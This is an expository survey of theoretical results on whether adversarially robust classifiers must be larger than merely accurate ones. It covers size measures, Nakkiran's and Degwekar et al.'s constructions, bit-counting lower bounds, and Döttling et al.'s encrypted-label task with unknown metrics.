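# Classifier size and adversarial robustness: when robustness requires a larger model

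## What a classifier's size is and what robustness asks of it

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, for example "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A classifier is adversarially robust if small, deliberately chosen changes to its input cannot change the label. Many trained neural networks, including very accurate ones, lack this property. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the discovery of this weakness to two independent groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues treated evading a classifier as a minimisation problem, and their solutions worked against both support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and neural networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

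Researchers have since offered several explanations, one of which is that a robust classifier sometimes has to be much larger than one that is only accurate. Aleksander Madry and colleagues reported experimental evidence for this in 2017, and theorists later proved it for specially constructed tasks. For some tasks, a short classifier can be accurate but never robust, while a much longer one, which may store the whole training set, can be both. How much such a theorem means in practice depends on its definition of size, which varies between papers.

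### A fixed algorithm and the model it reads

*Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) separates a classifier into two parts. A learning algorithm takes labelled examples and produces a string of bits, the model. A classifying algorithm, which is the same whatever the training data, reads the model and a new input and outputs a label. In a neural network, the model is the list of trained weights, and the classifying algorithm is the code that multiplies and adds them. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the model is the list of training examples, and the classifying algorithm searches it for the one closest to the new input.

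The algorithm is kept separate from the model and cannot vary with the data. Otherwise, a programmer could paste the training set into the code and report a model of length zero. Everything that training contributes must therefore be stored in the model, and the model's length in bits, called its description size, limits how much that can be.

### Random changes and chosen changes

Defining a "small change" requires a metric and a perturbation budget. The metric measures how far a changed input is from the original, and the budget, usually written ε, is the largest distance an adversary may move an input. For images, two common metrics are the max norm (the largest change to any single pixel) and Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes). For strings of symbols, the Hamming metric counts the positions that differ. The choice of metric is somewhat arbitrary.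 As Döttling and colleagues point out, a slight shift or rotation of a picture is hard for a person to notice, and no single metric captures all such changes; the designer may not know during training which metric will apply.

Once a metric and a budget are in place, there are three error rates to compare, and Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, defines them side by side. Standard loss is the share of inputs that the classifier f labels wrongly:

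standard loss = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

Noise-robust loss is the same share after a random change Δ within the budget. Adversarial loss is the share of inputs on which at least one change within the budget produces an error:

adversarial loss = Pr[ some Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + Δ) ≠ y ]

The adversary knows the classifier and the input. Since Δ = 0 is always within the budget, adversarial loss is never below standard loss. If a classifier mislabels 4 images out of 100, and small changes can cause errors on 30 of the others, its standard loss is 0.04 and its adversarial loss is 0.34. Stability alone doesn't make a classifier robust under this definition, because a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable but has an adversarial loss as high as its standard loss.

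A small example shows how much the effects of random and chosen changes can differ. A classifier sorts grey-scale photographs into classes A and B. Each photograph has 10,000 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Photographs of class A tend to be slightly brighter, and the classifier labels a photograph "A" whenever its average pixel value is above 0.5. One photograph of class A has an average of 0.51, so the classifier labels it correctly.

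If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.02, the changes nearly cancel, and the average typically moves by 0.02/√10,000, or 0.0002. The label flips only if the average falls by 0.01, fifty times as much, which practically never happens by chance. An adversary who can also change each pixel by 0.02 lowers them all. The average drops to 0.49 and the label flips, though the photograph still shows the same thing. The two changes are equally large in both the max norm (0.02) and Euclidean distance (2.0), and differ only in their pattern of signs.

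A linear classifier labels x by the sign of a weighted sum w·x. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the max-norm change that an adversary can use to turn a score of s into −s. The adversary moves every coordinate by 2|s| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, in whichever direction pushes the score toward −s. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that if the weights stay the same size as inputs get longer, the effect of such a coordinated change on the score grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, while its max norm stays the same.

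Random noise adds up much more slowly than an adversarial change. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier in d dimensions withstands random noise about √d times larger than the smallest adversarial change, up to a constant that depends on how often the noise is allowed to change the label. In the photograph example, a chosen change of 0.01 per pixel reaches the boundary between the labels, whereas coin-toss noise would need about 0.5 per pixel (ignoring the ends of the grey scale) to flip the label one time in forty. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the comparison to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary does not curve too sharply. Tests with random noise are therefore poor evidence of adversarial robustness, and the evidence gets weaker as the dimension grows.

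### Distance from the boundary

Most classifiers compute a numerical score and then use it to choose a label. In the example, the score is the average pixel value minus 0.5, and its sign determines the label. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, and an input is robust exactly when its distance from that boundary is greater than the perturbation budget.

Finding this distance directly is hard for a neural network, so theorists often work with the slope of the score. The Lipschitz constant of a score F is the smallest number L such that, for every pair of inputs,

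|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L · distance(x, x′).

A small L means the function is smooth. The condition applies to the score, not the label, because the label jumps at the boundary and a function that jumps has no finite L.

Moving an input x by a distance r changes its score F(x) by at most L·r. The label can't flip unless the score reaches zero, so x is at least |F(x)|/L from the boundary. In the example, L is 1 in the max norm and 0.01 in Euclidean distance. For a score of 0.01, the bounds are therefore 0.01 and 1.0 respectively, and both are exact because the score is linear. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the gap between the two highest scores, which Brau and colleagues divide by √2·L in the Euclidean case.

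For curved scores, the bound can be far too cautious, because L is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space and a single steep region far from x can make it large. Computing L exactly for a neural network is also NP-hard, so no known efficient method works on every network. The usual substitute is to multiply the constants of the individual layers, which gives a valid upper limit on L. For ordinary trained networks, this limit is typically so high that the guaranteed distance is too small to be of much use.

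L also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 makes L 1,000 times larger, but no score changes sign, so the labels and the boundary stay the same. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to show that dividing any network's scores by its L gives a network with an L of 1 and the same accuracy and robustness. They also trained a network with an L of at most 1 to 99.96% accuracy on an image collection with random labels, so a small L does not by itself stop a network from fitting noise. In *LiST* (2026), a training method built on Lipschitz constraints, the temperature that many training losses divide scores by is a rescaling of L.

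The informative quantity is therefore the ratio of score to constant, which is why *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) bases its measure on that ratio. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) can use the raw constant because its functions have to come close to target values between −1 and 1, so shrinking a function to lower its constant would also worsen the fit.

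### Ways to measure size

The most direct measure of a classifier's size is the number of bits in the model. A model of 10¹⁰ bits takes up 1.25 gigabytes, at 8 bits per byte. If its parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) have 16 bits each, there are 625 million of them; at 32 bits each, there are 312.5 million. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the same calculation for GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, GPT-2 has 3.968 billion bits, or 0.496 gigabytes. At 16 bits, it has the same number of parameters but takes up half the space.

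Theoretical papers call the number of bits per parameter the bit complexity. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) defines it as the largest number of bits used for any one parameter, and multiplying that by the number of parameters gives an estimate of the whole model's length. A file can be longer than it needs to be. No algorithm can compute, in general, the length of the shortest possible description (the Kolmogorov complexity), so a file's size shows only that a description of that length exists. A theorem that rules out every model below some number of bits is strong in this respect, because it also covers compressed and rounded models.

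One way to measure a classifier's size is to count the functions that training could produce. If there are N of them, we can number them and store only the number of the chosen one, which takes log₂ N bits, rounded up. For example, 2²⁰ functions (about a million) need 20 bits. Conversely, a model of b bits can specify at most 2ᵇ functions. Counting functions and counting bits therefore agree as long as the fixed algorithm can recover a classifier from its number, though this step might be slow. Counting functions is useful in proofs because a theorist can bound the probability that one given function fits random data, then multiply by N to bound the probability that any of the N functions does.

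A network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, so log₂ N is infinite. Bubeck and Sellke therefore choose a finite grid of settings for the p parameters such that every network in the class computes nearly the same function as some network on the grid. If the settings lie in a region of diameter W, and the output changes at most J times as fast as the parameters do, then (1 + 60WJ/ε)ᵖ grid points suffice, where ε here is the tolerance on the squared error. The logarithm of that number is p log₂(1 + 60WJ/ε), which is about 26 bits per parameter when WJ/ε is a million, in the same range as real number formats. Under these conditions, parameter count, bits and the logarithm of class size agree up to a logarithmic factor. They no longer agree when weights may be enormous or extremely precise, because a few parameters can then hold very many bits.

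Trained networks store much less information than their files could hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can compress them only by memorizing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. At 3.51 bits per parameter, the model of 10¹⁰ bits above would store about 2.2 billion bits of training data, less than a quarter of its own length.

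In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) got a similar figure, 3.95 bits, when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen network. Three adapters with about 37,000 parameters each stored between 2.03 and 3.06 bits per parameter, depending on which layers they modified, so the same number of parameters can store quite different amounts of information. Both papers measured language models under one style of training, so their figures show how much the weights stored in that training, and the weights might be able to hold more.

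The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures a class of functions by the labellings it can produce. A class shatters a set of m points if, for each of the 2ᵐ ways to label them with 0 and 1, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the rules "answer 1 if x is greater than t", one for each number t, can give a single point either label. But no rule can label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0, so the class has VC dimension 1 even though it contains infinitely many rules.

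Shattering m points takes at least 2ᵐ functions, so the VC dimension is at most log₂ N, which is at most the number of bits in the model. The VC dimension can be much smaller than log₂ N. If t is stored as a 32-bit number, for example, log₂ N is about 32 but the VC dimension is still 1. A proof that robustness needs a large VC dimension therefore shows that it needs many bits, but a small VC dimension does not show that few bits are enough.

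Networks with the same number of parameters can also have different VC dimensions. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) studied networks whose units compute piecewise linear functions, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With W weights in L layers, the largest possible VC dimension lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. At the same number of weights, a network with ten times as many layers can have roughly ten times the VC dimension. If the units compute piecewise constant functions instead, the largest possible VC dimension is of order W log W, regardless of depth.

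*Running time.* Size can also mean the number of steps a classifier takes, or the number of gates in a circuit that computes it. For a plain feed-forward network, this tracks the parameter count, because each weight is used in about one multiplication per input. A small circuit always has a short description, since s gates can be described in roughly s log s bits, but a short description may take extremely long to run. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine, for every position, whether White can force a win, but searching all continuations to find out is infeasible for most positions. A stored table of answers would be fast to consult but impossibly long. Nakkiran uses running time for one of his two main constructions, and its result does not translate directly into a number of bits.

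### Short rules and lookup tables

Suppose a classifier must label strings of 30 bits. If the label is 1 exactly when the string has more ones than zeros, a model of a few hundred bits can compute the label. A lookup table that lists every string's label is equally accurate but has 2³⁰ entries, about 134 megabytes. If coin tosses set the labels instead, any of 2 to the power 2³⁰ labellings is possible, and almost none of them has a description noticeably shorter than its table. Whether a short classifier exists therefore depends on the task, even without a robustness requirement.

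A compact classifier is one whose model is much smaller than the data it was trained on. A memorising classifier has a model that contains all or most of the training data, or as much information. Bubeck and Sellke describe a simple one. Store every training point xᵢ with its label yᵢ, place a smooth bump around each point, and add the bumps up:

f(x) = Σ g(‖x − xᵢ‖) · yᵢ

Here g falls from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. If the training points are at least distance 1 apart, f gives each its exact label and changes gradually around it. For n points in d dimensions, f stores n(d + 1) numbers. That makes 47.1 million numbers for MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. At a new input more than distance 1 from all the stored points, f is zero and assigns no label, so fitting the training data smoothly is far from enough to make a classifier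 robust on new data.

A network can be larger or smaller than its training data. The MNIST images take up about 376 million bits at 8 bits per pixel, the same as a network with 23.5 million 16-bit parameters. At the storage rates measured on language models, though, a network would need over 100 million parameters to store that much data. Large language models are usually compact in this sense. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters that takes up about 32 gigabytes, while its training text took up about 7 terabytes, roughly 220 times as much.

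Without a limit on model size, some questions about robustness have a trivial answer. Döttling and colleagues consider a learner that only copies the training data into the model. The classifying algorithm can then do the training when an input arrives, using any information that has become available since, including the adversary's metric. If robust training is possible with that information, this classifier is robust. Döttling and colleagues therefore require the model to be significantly smaller than the training data.

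## Tasks where only complex classifiers can be robust (2018–2019)

In 2018, the best known defence for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, labelled fewer than half of the images correctly when an adversary could change each pixel value by about 0.01. Ordinary classifiers labelled more than 95% of unaltered images correctly. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) reports these figures and lists four possible explanations: no robust classifier exists for such tasks, one exists but finding it takes too much training data, finding it takes too much computation, or researchers had not yet found the right algorithm. In January 2019, Nakkiran added a fifth possible explanation, the size of the classifier.

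### Explanations that leave size out

Some theory supports the claim that no robust classifier exists. In 2018, Alhussein Fawzi and co-authors studied images that come from a generator, a function that turns random Gaussian vectors into pictures. They proved that no classifier of these images can withstand changes of a constant size to the vectors, even though a typical vector has length √d in d dimensions. The pictures change by at most that constant times the generator's Lipschitz constant, so the result is weak when the Lipschitz constant is large. Bubeck and colleagues suspect that it is large for real photographs, since people label photographs robustly and with few errors.

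Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals y with probability 0.95, and each of d weak features equals ηy plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where η is small. The average of the weak features predicts y with more than 99% accuracy when η is at least 3/√d. But an adversary who can change each feature by 2η can make the weak features look typical of the opposite label. A classifier with error rate δ without attack is therefore at most 19δ accurate under attack, so one that is 99% accurate drops to 19% or less. This bound holds for every classifier, so more data or a larger model cannot help.

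In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images with different labels come to each other in four image collections. In CIFAR-10, the smallest max-norm distance between two such training images is 0.212, while experimenters usually let the adversary change an image by at most 0.031. In a collection of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance is 0.094 with the same limit on the adversary, after three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257 are excluded. If members of different classes are always at least 2r apart, the rule "choose the class with the nearest member" is robust to changes smaller than r, because such a change leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. The measurements are therefore good evidence that robust classifiers exist for these tasks, though they cover only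 the images in the collections. They don't show that a small robust classifier exists, because the rule requires comparing the input with every possible member of every class.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a shortage of data can explain why classifiers are not robust. In their model, the two classes are Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, and one training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes on the order of √d examples. Bubeck and colleagues showed that, under fairly mild conditions, the gap cannot get much larger. If a list of N candidates contains a robust classifier, a learner can pick the candidate with the fewest adversarial errors on its training set, and a number of examples proportional to log N is enough for that classifier to remain robust on new inputs.

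*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved that for a class of given VC dimension, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning needs in the worst case over data distributions. This is compatible with the Gaussian example, where ordinary learning is much easier than in the worst case. Their learner fits a robust classifier to every subset of the training examples and takes a majority vote. The vote usually lies outside the original class. Learners must be allowed to leave the class because Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had earlier given a class of VC dimension 1 in which no learner restricted to the class can succeed. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that the vote may be a form of overparameterisation. The most direct way to represent it is to store the whole training set, so learning from fewer examples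 may require a larger classifier.

As for computation, Bubeck and colleagues hid the difference between two classes in a secret low-dimensional subspace, where each class matches a Gaussian in many of its moments (averages of powers of the coordinates). An algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, as most training methods do, needs exponentially many averages to find the difference. They then added one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. This coordinate gives the label, so ordinary learning becomes trivial, but an adversary with a budget above ρ can erase it. Most later constructions reuse this coordinate.

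Too little data and too little computation both make it hard to find a robust classifier. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, pointed out that a robust classifier could also be known but take too long to run. In their example, the task is to tell whether an n-bit string is truly random or comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. Trying all seeds solves the task robustly but takes exponential time. However, no efficient classifier is accurate in this example, even on unaltered strings. Nakkiran wanted tasks where a simple classifier is accurate and withstands random noise, but every adversarially robust classifier is complex. In such a task, training a simple classifier longer or on more data cannot make it robust.

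### Many weak coordinates

In Nakkiran's first construction, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, each of the n input coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. The simple classifiers are the linear ones, which take the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates.

Suppose n = 40,000 and the classifier predicts y from the sign of the sum of the coordinates. If y is +1, the sum averages 800 with a standard deviation of 200, so it falls below zero only about 3 times in 100,000. Random noise of up to 0.5 per coordinate raises that to about 6 in 100,000. An adversary who can change each coordinate by up to 0.5 can lower the sum by 20,000, which always makes the prediction wrong. Even a change of 0.03 per coordinate can lower the sum by 1,200, which flips the predicted label on about 98% of inputs.

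Other weights do not help much. The adversary can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, whereas the label contributes, on average, at most 0.02 times that sum. (Nakkiran's proof has 0.01, a slip that does not affect the argument.) With ε above 0.02, the average score under attack therefore has the wrong sign, and the classifier is right only when chance pushes the score unusually far the other way. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its mean, bounds the probability of this happening. For ε = 0.5, it implies that every linear classifier has an adversarial loss of at least 11%. The bound is weak because it has to cover classifiers that read very few coordinates, which lose little accuracy to the adversary but have low accuracy even without an attack.

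Nakkiran makes this trade-off precise for classifiers that add up some k of the coordinates with equal weight. The probability of being right under attack is at most exp(−(ε − 0.02)²k/2), which shrinks as k grows. The standard loss is at least 0.49ᵏ, the probability that all k coordinates are wrong. Eliminating k gives

adversarial loss + (standard loss)^γ ≥ 1,

where γ depends only on ε and is about 0.16 for ε = 0.5. A standard loss of 1% then implies an adversarial loss of at least 52%, and a standard loss of one in a million implies at least 89%. The exact figures at small k are worse than the bound. One coordinate is right 51% of the time, with or without an attack. Three coordinates are right 51.5% of the time without an attack, but only 13% with one, because all three then have to agree with the label.

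This conflict resembles the one that Tsipras and colleagues described, but it has a different cause. Here a classifier can be both accurate and robust if it rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 and then adds the results. A change smaller than 1 cannot move a coordinate past zero, so rounding undoes the attack and the adversarial loss equals the original standard loss. A trade-off observed among trained networks could therefore come from the kind of classifier used, even when the task allows both accuracy and robustness.

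However, rounding takes very few bits to describe. It is the same operation for every coordinate, so it can be part of the fixed classifying algorithm without making the model any larger. A neural network can do the same job for ε = 0.5 with two ReLU units per coordinate, which together compute 2x cut off at −1 and 1. This adds 80,000 units in the example, making the network much larger by parameter count, but all the units repeat the same few numbers. The construction separates linear classifiers from non-linear ones, but not short models from long ones.

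### One fragile coordinate and a hard function

For the second construction, Nakkiran takes a function g that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. An example consists of a uniformly random string z preceded by one more coordinate:

x = (εg(z), z), with label y = g(z).

The fragile classifier checks whether the first coordinate is above ε/2. It is always right on unaltered inputs, without computing g. An adversary with budget ε can set that coordinate to 0 on every input, and then only z carries information about the label. If ε is below 1/2, a robust classifier can recover z by rounding, but it still has to compute g(z).

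In this short version, random noise sometimes fools the fragile classifier, because noise of up to ε in one coordinate crosses the threshold a quarter of the time. The full version therefore spreads the label over n pairs of numbers. The two numbers in a pair differ by 2ε if g(z) = 1 and are equal if g(z) = 0, with distance measured around a circle from 0 to 1. When g(z) = 1, each pair is still at least 2ε apart after noise with probability 1/2, so a classifier that looks for at least one such pair misses with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million for n = 20. But an adversary can close the gap in every pair by moving both numbers ε toward each other. A similar code hides the bits of z, so that each coordinate on its own is uniformly distributed.

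Nakkiran states the result in terms of running time. If no algorithm that runs within some exponential time bound can predict g noticeably better than random guessing, then no classifier within that bound can do so under attack. A robust classifier could still have a short description. For example, suppose all functions on n bits are listed in dictionary order of their tables, and g is the first one that is hard in this sense. This definition is nearly a complete description of g, so a robust classifier can be very short, though it would take an extremely long time to run. A lower bound on the number of bits in the classifier requires a g with no short description.

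### Counting the bits

A random g will do. Suppose that coin tosses set all 2ⁿ values of g, and that the classifying algorithm was fixed beforehand. Take any one model. With the first coordinate set to 0, the model gives some answer for each string z, and each answer matches g(z) with probability 1/2, independently of the others. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this model is right on at least 90% of the strings is at most

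exp(−2 · 0.4² · 2ⁿ) = exp(−0.32 · 2ⁿ).

There are 2ˢ models of s bits, so the probability that any of them reaches 90% is at most 2ˢ · exp(−0.32 · 2ⁿ). This is below 1 unless

s ≥ 0.32 · 2ⁿ / ln 2 ≈ 0.46 · 2ⁿ.

For n = 20 there are 1,048,576 strings, and the full table of g takes about 1.05 million bits, or 131 kilobytes. By the formula, a robust accuracy of 90% needs about 484,000 bits. The chance that a random g has a 480,000-bit model with that robust accuracy is below 1 in 10¹²⁰⁰. The fragile classifier has perfect standard accuracy and needs no stored bits.

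Hoeffding's inequality gives a slightly loose bound here. Counting exactly how many tables agree with a given one on a certain share of strings gives a stricter requirement, and the best possible lossy compression of the table nearly meets it.

| Accuracy under attack | Bits needed (Hoeffding) | Bits needed (exact count) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 75% | 189,000 | 198,000 |
| 90% | 484,000 | 557,000 |
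| 99% | 726,000 | 964,000 |

The required classifier size rises steadily with the required accuracy, and a classifier that is only slightly better than chance can be quite short. Each additional input bit doubles every figure in the table. At n = 40, 90% robust accuracy requires a classifier of more than 60 gigabytes.

The example also fits the explanation that robust learning needs too much data. A learner that learns g only from random examples has to see about 80% of the strings and guess the rest to reach 90% accuracy, which takes about 1.7 million examples. So a random g does not separate the need for more data from the need for a larger model. But the counting argument shows that a small model would fail even with unlimited data.

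### Protecting the input with a code

The second construction depends on the max norm, where the adversary can move every coordinate but only slightly, so rounding recovers z. In the Hamming metric an adversary can flip whole bits. Flipping one bit of z produces a different string with an unrelated label, and then no classifier can be robust. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, deal with this by means of an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits to a message so that a decoder can restore it after some of them have changed. Their two classes are

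class 0: (0, Encode(z, g(z)))
class 1: (1, Encode(z, 1 − g(z)))

The code turns n + 1 bits into m bits, where m is a constant multiple of n. The first bit of the input is the label. A classifier that reads only this bit is always right on unaltered inputs, but an adversary can fool it by flipping that bit. A robust classifier ignores the first bit, decodes the rest to get z and one further bit c, and answers 0 if c equals g(z) and 1 otherwise. It still answers correctly when up to m/8 bits of the code are flipped, because the decoder can correct that many errors.

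Degwekar and colleagues proved that if g is hard on average, no polynomial-time classifier does noticeably better than chance once an adversary has set the front bit to 0. The proof needs no cryptographic assumption, since a random g is hard enough. The argument also works with other definitions of "efficient", provided that g is too hard for every efficient classifier but can be computed by some inefficient one. If g is random, the bit count from the previous example still applies.

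A drawback of a random g is that producing the examples also requires the whole table. Degwekar and colleagues therefore give a version with a one-way permutation, a reshuffling of the n-bit strings that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The data source picks a string, applies the permutation, and computes one bit of information about the original string. A classifier sees only the permuted string and has to work out the bit. Sampling is now fast and robust classification is still slow, but the classifier no longer needs to be long, because a short program can reverse the permutation by trying every string. More generally, if a short program generates the data and the set of possible inputs is finite, another short program can find a robust classifier by exhaustive search, provided one exists. A lower bound on the classifier's size in bits that allows unlimited running time must therefore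 involve something that has no short description, such as a random table.

The paper also has a task in which the obstacle is purely one of learning. It replaces g with a pseudorandom function, which anyone who has a short secret key can compute quickly, and which looks random to everyone else. If one-way functions exist, as nearly all of cryptography assumes, no efficient learner can find a classifier that beats chance under attack. Yet a fast, robust classifier exists, and its model is just the key. With 128-bit strings the key can have 128 bits, whereas a random table would have 2¹²⁸. From examples alone, no efficient learner can tell which of the two tasks it is facing. The failure of every small network that anyone has trained on a task is thus weak evidence that small robust networks do not exist for it. (Later work on learners with limited computation connects this kind of hardness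 to parameter counts.)

### Whether such tasks resemble real ones

Photographs have no coordinate that reveals the label, and nobody expects the difference between cats and dogs to be a random lookup table. Nakkiran concedes that a function hard for all exponential-time algorithms is unlikely to occur in nature, but argues that g need only be hard for the classifiers under consideration, such as neural networks of bounded size. On this view, some features of an image are easy to read but also easy to destroy. Without them, a classifier must solve a harder problem, which may be beyond the networks in use.

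Tsipras and colleagues found some evidence for the fragile features. When they trained linear classifiers on MNIST, the standard one gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain strength. The other half of the reply, that the remaining problem is too hard for current networks, is an assumption, and a much weaker claim than the theorem for a random g. A function can be too hard for one kind of network but easy for a slightly larger or differently built one, as in the rounding example, so the reply gives no reason to expect an exponential gap, or even a large one. Bubeck and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own hard task. They called a proof for natural distributions the most important open question, and noted that researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images looks like.

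In contrast, Degwekar and colleagues suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can probably find it. They prove that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn would yield a one-way function and, under further conditions, a weak form of public-key encryption, and they would be very surprised if ordinary image classification yielded cryptography. The theorem covers only tasks in which a single attack algorithm works against all efficiently learned classifiers. They do not know whether it holds when the attack may depend on the classifier.

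Even if their optimism is justified, robust classifiers may have to be large. "Efficient" in these theorems means polynomial, and a network a thousand times the size of an accurate but fragile one can be polynomial in size.

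## A task where robustness to an unknown metric means storing everything (2020)

In the tasks of 2018 and 2019, the learner could know from the start which changes the adversary was allowed to make. Döttling and colleagues asked what happens if the learner finds this out only after training. A learner that stores all its training data can put off the training until it knows the metric, so the only possible disadvantage of not knowing the metric in advance is a longer model.

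Döttling and colleagues constructed a task in which a compact classifier can be robust if the learner knows the metric, but a robust classifier needs thousands of times as many bits if the learner doesn't.

### Metrics that protect some of the features

Defences often fail when the metric changes. Döttling and colleagues cite Sharma and Chen, who attacked a well-known defence using a different metric from the one it was built for. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports a similar failure in malware detectors. One attack slightly alters every pixel of an image that represents the program, and another makes a few changes to the program itself while preserving its structure. Training against the program changes gave no robustness to the pixel changes, and training against the pixel changes did not consistently help against the program changes. For this reason, *A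 Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains networks against only one type of change and tests them on 23.

Robustness to an unknown metric doesn't always require storing everything. Döttling and colleagues mention a training method by Croce and Hein that gives guarantees for a whole family of metrics, including the max norm and Euclidean distance. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) studies learners that need no explicit description of the permitted changes but have some other form of access to them. In the 2020 task, the learner has no such access before the model is finished, and the possible metrics differ much more than the max norm and Euclidean distance do.

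These metrics are weighted versions of the Hamming metric. An input x consists of n features, each of which can be a long string. Feature i has a positive weight wᵢ, and the distance between two inputs is the total weight of the features in which they differ:

distance(x, x′) = sum of wᵢ over all i with xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ

The adversary must keep this distance below 1. Döttling and colleagues choose a set T of features to protect, and give each feature in T the weight 1 and every other feature the weight 1/n. Changing even one protected feature brings the distance to at least 1, so the adversary can't change any of them. Changing all the unprotected features gives a distance of (n − |T|)/n, which is less than 1 as long as T contains at least one feature. The size of a change within a feature doesn't affect the distance, so the adversary can set every unprotected feature to any value.

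Each choice of T gives a different metric. A learner that knows T can build a classifier that uses only protected features, but without knowing T, it has to prepare for every possible choice.

### Three encrypted copies of the label

The simplest version of the task has three features, and each is an encryption of the label b under its own key:

x = (Enc(k₁, b), Enc(k₂, b), Enc(k₃, b))

The encryption has to be randomised, so that two encryptions of the same bit under the same key look unrelated. Otherwise each key would produce only two ciphertexts (encrypted messages), and one labelled example would reveal which one stands for which label.

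Suppose for now that the learner receives all three keys directly, that each key is ℓ bits long, and that the metric protects two of the three features. If the model has room for one key, the learner might store k₁. The classifier then decrypts the first ciphertext and outputs the result, which is always correct on unaltered inputs.

For an input with label 0, if T is {1, 2} or {1, 3}, the adversary cannot change the first ciphertext, and the classifier still answers 0. If T is {2, 3}, the adversary replaces the first ciphertext with an encryption of 1, a perturbation of size 1/3, and the classifier decrypts it and answers 1. The other two ciphertexts still contain the right label, but the classifier cannot read them without their keys, so the attack works on every input.

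A learner given T = {2, 3} before training would have stored k₂ or k₃ instead. That model would be the same length as the one that failed, and no permitted change could make it misclassify an input. If T were drawn at random, a single stored key would belong to a protected feature with probability 2/3. But here the adversary chooses T after training, and it can find out which key the model contains by trying the three possible replacements on it.

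A classifier with room for all three keys decrypts all three ciphertexts and takes a majority vote. The adversary can falsify only one ciphertext, so the majority is still correct whichever metric applies.

Suppose a model contains two keys, k₁ and k₂, and the adversary falsifies the first ciphertext. The classifier then decrypts one 0 and one 1. The mismatch reveals the attack, but the classifier cannot recover the label because it has no way to determine which copy is genuine. If it were given the metric at that point, it could use a protected copy, since at least one of any two features is protected.

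### Keys that are useless in part

The argument depends on keys taking up a lot of storage, but ordinary keys are small. At 256 bits each, 10,000 keys take up only 320 kilobytes, so every model could include them all.

Longer keys alone do not solve the problem. If a scheme padded a 256-bit key with ten billion random bits that it never used, a model could leave out the padding and still decrypt everything. A scheme would fail more subtly if each encryption depended on one randomly chosen bit of the key. A model that stored a tenth of every key could then decrypt about a tenth of the features of each input, and the adversary could not tell in advance which ones.

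Cryptographers had already studied very long keys for a different purpose. *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Kane and Rogaway, 2016) used them to defend against malware that tries to smuggle a user's key out of a computer. Its schemes derive a short working key from the bits at many random positions in the long one. With 500 positions, an attacker who has half of the long key and guesses the missing bits gets all 500 right with probability 0.75⁵⁰⁰, which is below 10⁻⁶². Storing a cleverly chosen summary instead of half the bits raises this probability, but it remains tiny. An attacker who has 99% of the key and guesses the rest gets all 500 bits right about 8% of the time.

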